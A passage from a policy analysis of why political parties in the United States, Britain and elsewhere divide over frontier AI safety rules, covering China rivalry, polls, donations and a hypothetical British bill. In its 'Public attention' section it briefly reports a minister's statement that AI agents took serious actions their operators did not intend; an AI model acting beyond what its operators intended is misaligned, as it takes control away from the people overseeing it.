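| Technology decoupling bills among these | 30 | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| Any mention of China, August to December | 365 | 337 | 28 | 8% |

Democrats sponsored 36 of the 217 substantive bills on subjects other than technology, or 17 percent. They were much more active on technology than on the rest of China policy, as the explanation predicts. Republicans still sponsored most of the technology bills, although a party that controls both chambers has more reason to introduce bills of every kind. Many of the technology bills concern routers, batteries, drones or cars, and none of the counts covers domestic safety rules.

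Zhang notes that the annual defense law Congress passed in December 2025 pushes the armed forces to adopt AI faster but also calls for risk-based testing standards in the intelligence agencies and more reporting on autonomous weapons. Those cautionary provisions bind the government rather than private companies, so Republicans could vote for them without accepting the kind of mandates they usually oppose.

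A better test would be to go through every speech in Congress that mentions the AI race and record whether the speaker cites the race to argue for or against safety rules. No one appears to have published such a count by party. The forum post *What Washington Says About AGI* comes closest, but its scores don't show which safety rules members support.

The race with China seems to strengthen whatever view of regulation a politician already has. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to keep China from building advanced AI first, and they also required safety reports from American developers. Trump's officials wanted to win the same race but concluded that American developers needed fewer rules.

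### What voters choose

In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead over China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. Support for safety rules was stronger than in the Politico poll described earlier, in which voters split over whether to slow down. This may be because stricter rules sound like a smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

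The party gap may be new. In June 2024, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to build the most powerful systems, according to TIME. However, the question described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could choose caution out of concern for national security. Change Research did not offer that choice.

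Fear that the United States is behind China in AI doesn't explain why Republican voters support AI regulation less than Democrats do. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 9 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans thought the United States was. If voters opposed regulation because they thought their country was behind, Democrats would oppose it more than Republicans do. But people who think their country is ahead may worry more about giving up the lead.

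### Experiments on rivalry with China

Polls can't show whether hearing about the race changes anyone's mind, because people who already dislike regulation may agree with an argument against it. Several experiments come close to testing this, but none in the table measured support for safety rules on frontier AI.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
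| Arms-race messages, 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Messages about staying ahead of China, the risks of an arms race, or common humanity | Support for military AI and for cooperation with China |
| Warnings about China, 2023 | 3,335 American partisans | Whether a warning about China came from Biden's administration, Trump's or nonpartisan experts | Views on military spending, trade, research exchange and aid to companies |
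| Technology ownership, 2025 | 199 Americans | Whether a technology was domestic or foreign, and how advanced it was | Whether government should restrict or encourage its use |
| Conflict with China, 2025 | 3,281 Americans | The source of a story about possible conflict | Support for limiting civil liberties |

The first of these experiments is the most relevant because it tested messages about AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that most of the messages changed opinions little. The exception was a message about the dangers of an arms race, and people who received it favored cooperation with China more than investment in military AI. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. But the researchers ran the experiment before ChatGPT and before most Americans had heard politicians argue about AI.

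The 2023 experiment is the best evidence on party differences. Researchers told some participants that the risk of conflict with China was the highest since the Cold War and that China was the top threat to American technological competitiveness. They then measured support for four policies on five-point scales. The warning came in three versions, and all 24 estimated effects, one for each combination of version, policy and party, were positive. Both Democrats and Republicans became more supportive of a tough policy, even when the warning came from the other party's president.

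Trump's warning appeared to widen the party gap on military spending by 0.20 points, but that could be chance. Biden's warning moved Democrats 0.24 points more than Republicans on restricting scientific exchange, which narrowed the gap. An earlier version of the experiment, in 2019, had suggested that a warning from Trump drove the parties' supporters further apart. The researchers suspected that the results changed because both parties had come to see China as a threat. A shared rival thus seems to move both parties' voters in the same direction on foreign policy, but none of the warnings reduced people's dislike of the other party.

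Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* reports a pilot in which people rated whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, with higher scores meaning more encouragement. Advanced technology averaged 3.5 when it came from the United States and 2.6 when it came from a rival. The 0.9-point gap is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.1, but the sample was small and the paper gives no results by party. People wanted tighter control of a rival's technology, but we can't tell from this whether they wanted looser control of their own.

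The fourth experiment, in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025), comes closest to the theory of securitization. It examined whether people accept limits on civil liberties when politicians from their own party call for them in the name of national security. An equivalent experiment on AI would examine whether voters give up a safety rule for the same reason.

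*US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports the most suggestive result. In its experiment, Chinese internet users who were reminded of technological competition with the United States became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. In this case, rivalry made people less cautious about their own country's companies. It is unknown whether rivalry would have the same effect on Americans deciding about AI safety, and whether it would affect one party more than the other.

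A direct test would be simple but would need a large sample. Researchers could tell half the participants that mandatory tests might let China take the lead, and then ask everyone about mandatory tests. With 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans, each of the four groups would have 500 people. If support is about 70 percent, the standard error of the difference between the parties' reactions is:

√(4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.041, or about 4 points

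The researchers could therefore reliably detect a party difference only if it were larger than about 8 points.

### Taiwan, Japan, Britain and the European Union

Treating a rival's technology as a security threat evidently need not turn one party against AI safety rules at home. China claims Taiwan, and Taiwan's parties disagree mainly about relations with China. Its government has banned DeepSeek's products from its agencies, so it treats Chinese AI as a security problem. If closeness to the Chinese threat split parties over AI safety, Taiwan's parties should have split first, but their dispute over the 2025 AI law was about whether to name an authority in charge.

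Japan is also a close rival of China, but its government presented its 2025 AI law mainly as a way to catch up in developing and using the technology. The law relies on companies' cooperation and has no penalties. The governing coalition, which lacked a majority in the lower house, passed it with support from the main opposition party. In Japan, as in Washington, the fear of falling behind led to mild rules, but Japan's largest parties did not split over them.

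In Britain the usual argument is about growth. Keir Starmer launched a plan in January 2025 for the country to make AI rather than buy it, and the Conservatives complained that the plan was uninspiring and would leave Britain behind. Both main parties therefore judged AI policy by growth, and Labour delayed its promised safety law without much pressure from the official opposition. Dependence on American companies can instead encourage regulation, because a country that relies on models it doesn't control has a reason to demand access to them, as ministers did through the cyber bill.

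European politicians worry about both growth and dependence. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, partly to help European companies compete. It largely kept the duties on the most powerful models. Those duties fall mostly on American companies, so the economic case for removing them is weaker in Europe than in the United States.

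These examples suggest, but don't prove, that fear of falling behind can weaken safety rules without dividing the parties. No one appears to have compared how often parties in these countries use that fear to argue against frontier AI rules. The nearest evidence is Chueri and Törnberg's study of speeches about work, in which right-wing parties talked more about national competitiveness. That theme could become partisan abroad if left-wing parties stopped using it.

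In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People in the two rival powers therefore don't seem to think that competition rules out regulation. Political ideology did not predict support across the seven countries combined, although the combined result could hide a divide within one of them.

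### Trump's talks with Xi

Trump talked about cooperating with China in the same months that he was citing the race with China as a reason to oppose safety rules. He and Xi Jinping, China's leader, discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Less than two weeks before the agreement, Trump had dismissed safety warnings in Ireland.

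Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

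The talks help test the argument about the race. If two countries would both prefer to test their models carefully, but each fears that the other will use the delay to get ahead, an agreement that binds both would remove the reason to hurry. A president who opposed safety rules only because of China should therefore welcome joint rules. In Shenzhen, however, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This suggests that Trump also dislikes regulation itself. He may also doubt that China would keep its word, and such vague guardrails would give him little reason to trust it.

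The talks also changed what Republican voters hear from their leaders. In the spring of 2026, Transformer reported, conservatives attacked Bernie Sanders for appearing with Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI. By November, the Republican president was discussing guardrails with Xi. In the Fox News poll in May, most Republicans had wanted the United States to regulate AI on its own. If pollsters repeated that question now and found Republicans more open to cooperation, that would suggest their earlier answers depended more on their leaders than on a settled view of China.

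## Which causes could spread to other democracies

Technology investors' donations and American pressure over online rules have already reached other democracies, but by December 2026 neither had visibly turned a major party against AI safety rules. A split in Britain would most likely start with a binding bill that Reform UK attacks and the Conservatives then oppose for fear of losing voters.

### Donations and Britain's reform of the law

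British parties received £87 million between July and September 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Geoghegan, *Donations cap time?*, 2026). Two cryptocurrency billionaires, Christopher Harborne and Ben Delo, gave £72 million of that to Reform UK, while the Conservatives and Labour each raised less than £4 million from private donors. According to *80% of Reform's funding comes from two crypto billionaires* (Geoghegan, 2026), the pair have provided more than 80 percent of all donations Reform has ever received. Their £72 million is about twice what a party may spend in a general election year, but British law sets no spending limit in other years.

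The American AI super PACs supported candidates of both parties, whereas nearly all of this money went to Reform. If AI investors also gave mainly to Reform, they would be more likely to divide British parties over AI than the super PACs were to divide American ones, because Reform would have donors to defend and its rivals could attack AI companies as Reform's backers.

There is no sign of this yet. Harborne and Delo made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, and a donor's industry is a poor guide to their views on AI. When Delo promised in 2019 to give away at least half his wealth, for example, he said he wanted to protect humanity's long-term future. The closest thing to AI money in the latest figures is £18,000 in sponsorship for Reform from Palantir, an American company that sells AI software to armed forces.

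The UK government's Representation of the People Bill would close some routes for foreign money. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, endorsed the bill in the Rycroft Review (2026) but wanted it to go further. He warned of a "potential new threat" from private citizens of allied countries, including the United States, who interfere in politics abroad. MHCLG, the ministry in charge of elections, lists the main changes in *Protecting UK democracy from hostile actors and foreign interference* (2026).

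| Source of money | Current law | Under the bill | What donors could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voters living abroad | No limit | £100,000 a year, including after a return to Britain until the donor has lived there for a full calendar year | Move to Britain, wait, and then give any amount |
| Voters living in Britain | No limit | No limit | Give any amount |
| Companies | Must have registered and do business in the country | Must show a real link to Britain or Ireland, and may give no more than a year's post-tax profits | Give large sums through a profitable British company with a foreign owner |
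| Cryptocurrency | Legal | Banned, with effect from March 25, 2026 | Give ordinary money within the other rules |

The third row matters most for AI. Democracy for Sale's *How foreign billionaires pump millions into British politics* identified donations from genuine trading companies with foreign owners as a major loophole. An American AI developer whose British subsidiary earned £40 million after tax could apparently give all of it to one party, which is more than the party could spend in an election year.

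The cap on overseas donors would apply retrospectively. Reform may therefore have to return the latest donations from Harborne and Delo, who reportedly lived in Thailand and Hong Kong until very recently (Mortimer, *Why Reform UK Could Be Forced to Hand Back Their £72m Donations*, 2026).

That has made donation law a partisan dispute too. *Is anybody gonna find out?* (Kieran, 2026) reports that the Commons passed the bill by 411 votes to 102 in September, with five of Reform's eight MPs voting against it. One of them, Danny Kruger, called it "a flagrantly partisan attempt to kneecap Reform UK". Most of the other 97 opponents were presumably Conservatives. Westminster Brief's *Foreign Interference in UK Politics* reproduces an earlier debate in which a speaker objected that ministers had adopted retrospective caps without consulting the parties on how the caps would work.

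The bill is now in the House of Lords, where peers were preparing in late November to examine its rules on political money. By then the government had tabled almost 300 amendments (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026). Some MPs and peers want an annual cap on every donor, which would do more to block this route because moving to Britain would no longer help. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, suggested a cap of £1 million (Byline Times, 2026). Andy Burnham supported a cap before he entered Parliament in 2026 (Transparency International UK, *Just seven donors account for 74% of party donations this year*, 2026). But Ryan (*How might a cap on donations affect political party income*, 2026) describes modeling in which a cap would have substantially reduced parties' income around the 2024 election, which gives every party that relies on large gifts a reason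 to hesitate.

### Accusations of censorship

American politicians themselves now take the argument about censorship to other countries. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" (Kaye 2026, *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*). Breton had also overseen the drafting of the EU's AI Act, but American officials attacked him over the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

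That month the American official Sarah Rogers met right-wing think tanks and leading members of Reform on a "freedom of speech tour", according to RUSI's *The Emerging US Influence Threat to British Democracy*. The State Department also reportedly planned to fund sympathetic think tanks in Europe. Elon Musk can spread the same argument through X, which he owns, and has commented on politics in Britain, Germany, France and Brazil, according to The Record.

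Britain has already had one dispute over alleged censorship involving an AI product. In January 2026 people used Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, and the communications regulator opened an investigation into X. Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse to censor. But this dispute, too, was about online safety law rather than frontier AI.

The people making this argument are also unpopular in Britain. RUSI cites polls in which 81 percent of Britons had an unfavorable view of Donald Trump in early 2026 and 71 percent had an unfavorable view of Musk a year earlier. Their unpopularity would matter less to a party that needs only a minority of voters. Labour won its large majority in 2024 with about a third of the vote, so Reform could gain from an argument that most of the country dislikes.

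### Trade and visa pressure

The United States can also put trade pressure on countries whose rules it opposes. RUSI reports that Britain's Online Safety Act was a key obstacle in its trade talks with the United States. In June 2025, Canada withdrew a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Such pressure can evidently change a policy, but whether it splits the parties depends on how the opposition responds.

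A conservative party that wants good relations with a Republican president could argue that a safety law puts exports at risk. Support for the law would then look like disloyalty to an ally. But voters may see American threats as an attack on their country's right to make its own laws, and punish any party that seems to agree with those threats. Canada's Conservatives had a large lead in the polls at the start of 2025 and lost the election that April, after Trump had threatened the country with tariffs and annexation. The Liberals had also replaced their unpopular leader, so Trump was not the only cause. Still, parties elsewhere that look close to him risk a similar loss of support.

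Most of the known American pressure has concerned online speech and taxes. In April 2025, however, the American mission to the EU objected to a draft code of practice for the most powerful AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it. American officials have also helped Britain with testing, working with ministers in 2026 to preserve the AI Security Institute's access to new models.

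American courts may limit how the government uses visas. Techdirt reported that a federal court ruled in July 2026 against the State Department's policy of refusing visas to people who had worked on disinformation and similar subjects.

Restricting access to models could exert more pressure than restricting visas. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and needs American models, especially to find security flaws before attackers do. The Trump administration has already placed temporary export controls on two Anthropic models. If it withheld a model because of a British law, the opposition could blame the law for leaving hospitals and banks less secure. Ministers could answer that Britain needs its own rules because it depends on American models.

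### Local companies and data centers

France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, so both governments have a domestic AI company to protect. This tends to make a government more cautious about regulating AI, whatever its politics, as the talks on the AI Act showed. Domestic companies would divide parties only if one party represented most of the people who benefit from the industry, as Republicans do with coal and oil.

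Britain doesn't have that pattern yet. It has created AI growth zones in Oxfordshire, northeast England, Wales and Lanarkshire, where data centers get faster planning decisions and power connections. These areas elected MPs from at least three parties in 2024. Data centers also cause arguments about land, water and electricity, but a local campaign against one could include Conservatives, Greens and Labour councillors, whether or not they have a view on frontier models.

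### Public attention

Opposition parties gain little from disagreeing about a subject that voters ignore, but voters no longer ignore AI. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators didn't intend, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. He also said that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continues for another 15 months, models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long, so more incidents are likely before the next general election, due by August 2029.

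Greater attention doesn't determine which side a party takes. The Conservatives could accuse Labour of moving too slowly on its promised law, or of hurting growth by panicking. Parties might also disagree about which harms to address first. Breese describes British legislators as torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms, such as damage to mental health. A left-wing party that stressed present harms and a right-wing party that stressed cyberattacks could still vote for the same tests.

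### What is unlikely to travel

Three American features have no close British equivalent, although each has a partial substitute.

Members of Congress can lose their seats in primaries, but British parties choose their own candidates, and a sitting MP rarely faces an open contest for the nomination. Reform UK puts some of the same pressure on Conservative MPs, because their right-wing voters can switch to it.

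British ministers can write detailed regulations under powers granted by Parliament, although a prime minister can't sign an American-style executive order. Labour's clause in the cyber bill leaves most of the detail to such regulations. A later government could loosen them without repealing the act, so British policy could swing almost as quickly as American policy.

Finally, Britain limits election spending, but it has no general limit on donations or on party spending between elections. These gaps weaken the protection, as Reform's £72 million shows.

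### A worked case: a British frontier AI bill

Suppose that in 2027 Labour introduces a bill with three measures that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended: legal access to models before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop deployment. Suppose also that every party whips the vote, meaning its managers tell MPs how to vote and may punish those who refuse. This example is hypothetical, because no such bill existed in December 2026.

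Labour has 405 of the 650 seats. Even if every other party opposed the bill, about 85 Labour MPs would have to join them to defeat it. Opposition leaders would therefore choose their position mainly for its effect on voters and on their own members.

| Party | Possible gains from supporting the bill | Possible gains from opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Keeps its 2024 promise and satisfies backbenchers who want a law | Ministers who dropped the bill would avoid a quarrel with Washington and the blame for delayed models |
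| Conservatives | Credit for founding the institute, and a reputation for taking security seriously | A claim to defend British business, and fewer voters lost to Reform |
| Liberal Democrats | Consistency with their 2024 call for AI regulation | A chance to say the bill is too weak |
| Reform UK | Appeal to voters who distrust large technology companies | A campaign against state power and censorship that sets it apart from both main parties |
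| Greens and SNP | Some of what their members have asked for | A chance to demand stricter rules |

In one scenario, an AI agent has recently disrupted a hospital, and ministers consult Conservative leaders early and limit the bill to catastrophic risks. The developers say the rules are acceptable. The Conservatives would gain little by voting against protection for patients. They could present the bill as completing Rishi Sunak's work, and the main parties would probably pass it together.

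In another version, a developer announces that its next model will reach Britain three months late. An American trade official calls the bill discriminatory, and Reform promises to repeal it. Conservative leaders could then either agree with an unpopular government or compete with Reform. If they whipped against the bill, nearly all their MPs would probably follow. The distance between the main parties could go from almost 0 to almost 100 in a single vote, without most MPs changing their private views. Many Conservative voters would follow later, as party supporters did in Denmark.

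Competition from Reform is the most important of these conditions, because without it the Conservatives would have less reason to give up credit for a policy they started. The competition was intense in 2026. Steve Goodrich of Transparency International told Geoghegan that Reform was the "supposed next party of government". The Conservatives have already abandoned a cross-party agreement on climate policy under similar pressure.

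Parties competing over the bill would still need a complaint that voters understood. A delay to a model that people wanted for work would give them one, and so would a clause about what chatbots may say. A dispute over the safety evaluations themselves would be harder to campaign on. Ministers could therefore reduce the risk of a split by leaving speech and discrimination to other laws and by not holding the vote just before an election. Donations and American pressure would probably matter mainly because they gave Reform reasons to keep raising the issue. Heavy-handed American pressure could even help the bill if Conservative leaders were afraid of being seen to side with Trump.

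### If the pattern reverses

The American parties could also move closer together while parties abroad divide. Most Republican voters already want more regulation of AI, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A Republican presidential candidate could support mandatory tests in 2028 without having to explain a change of mind, especially after a serious incident. The parties might then agree on testing but still argue about preemption or which agency should run the tests.

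In other democracies, parties may divide by whether they are in office rather than along left–right lines. In Britain, for example, the Conservatives could start to demand the AI law that Labour has not introduced, which would put the country's main right-wing party on the side of stricter rules.

### Signs to watch

- **Campaign money:** An AI company or investor gives millions to one party, and that party later turns against mandatory tests. A gift that follows the change of position would be much weaker evidence.
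- **Chatbot bias:** A party leader outside the United States describes tests for cyberattacks or bioweapons as censorship.
- **American pressure:** Washington threatens tariffs or withholds models over a frontier AI law, and the main parties disagree about whether to give way.
- **Host country:** MPs whose constituencies depend on AI companies or data centers oppose a safety bill that their party colleagues support.
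- **Government and opposition:** Two parties exchange positions on a safety law after they trade places in office.
- **No major bill:** Parties that had seemed to agree divide as soon as a government publishes binding duties.
- **The presidency:** Many more Republicans vote for mandatory tests once a president supports them or Trump has left office.
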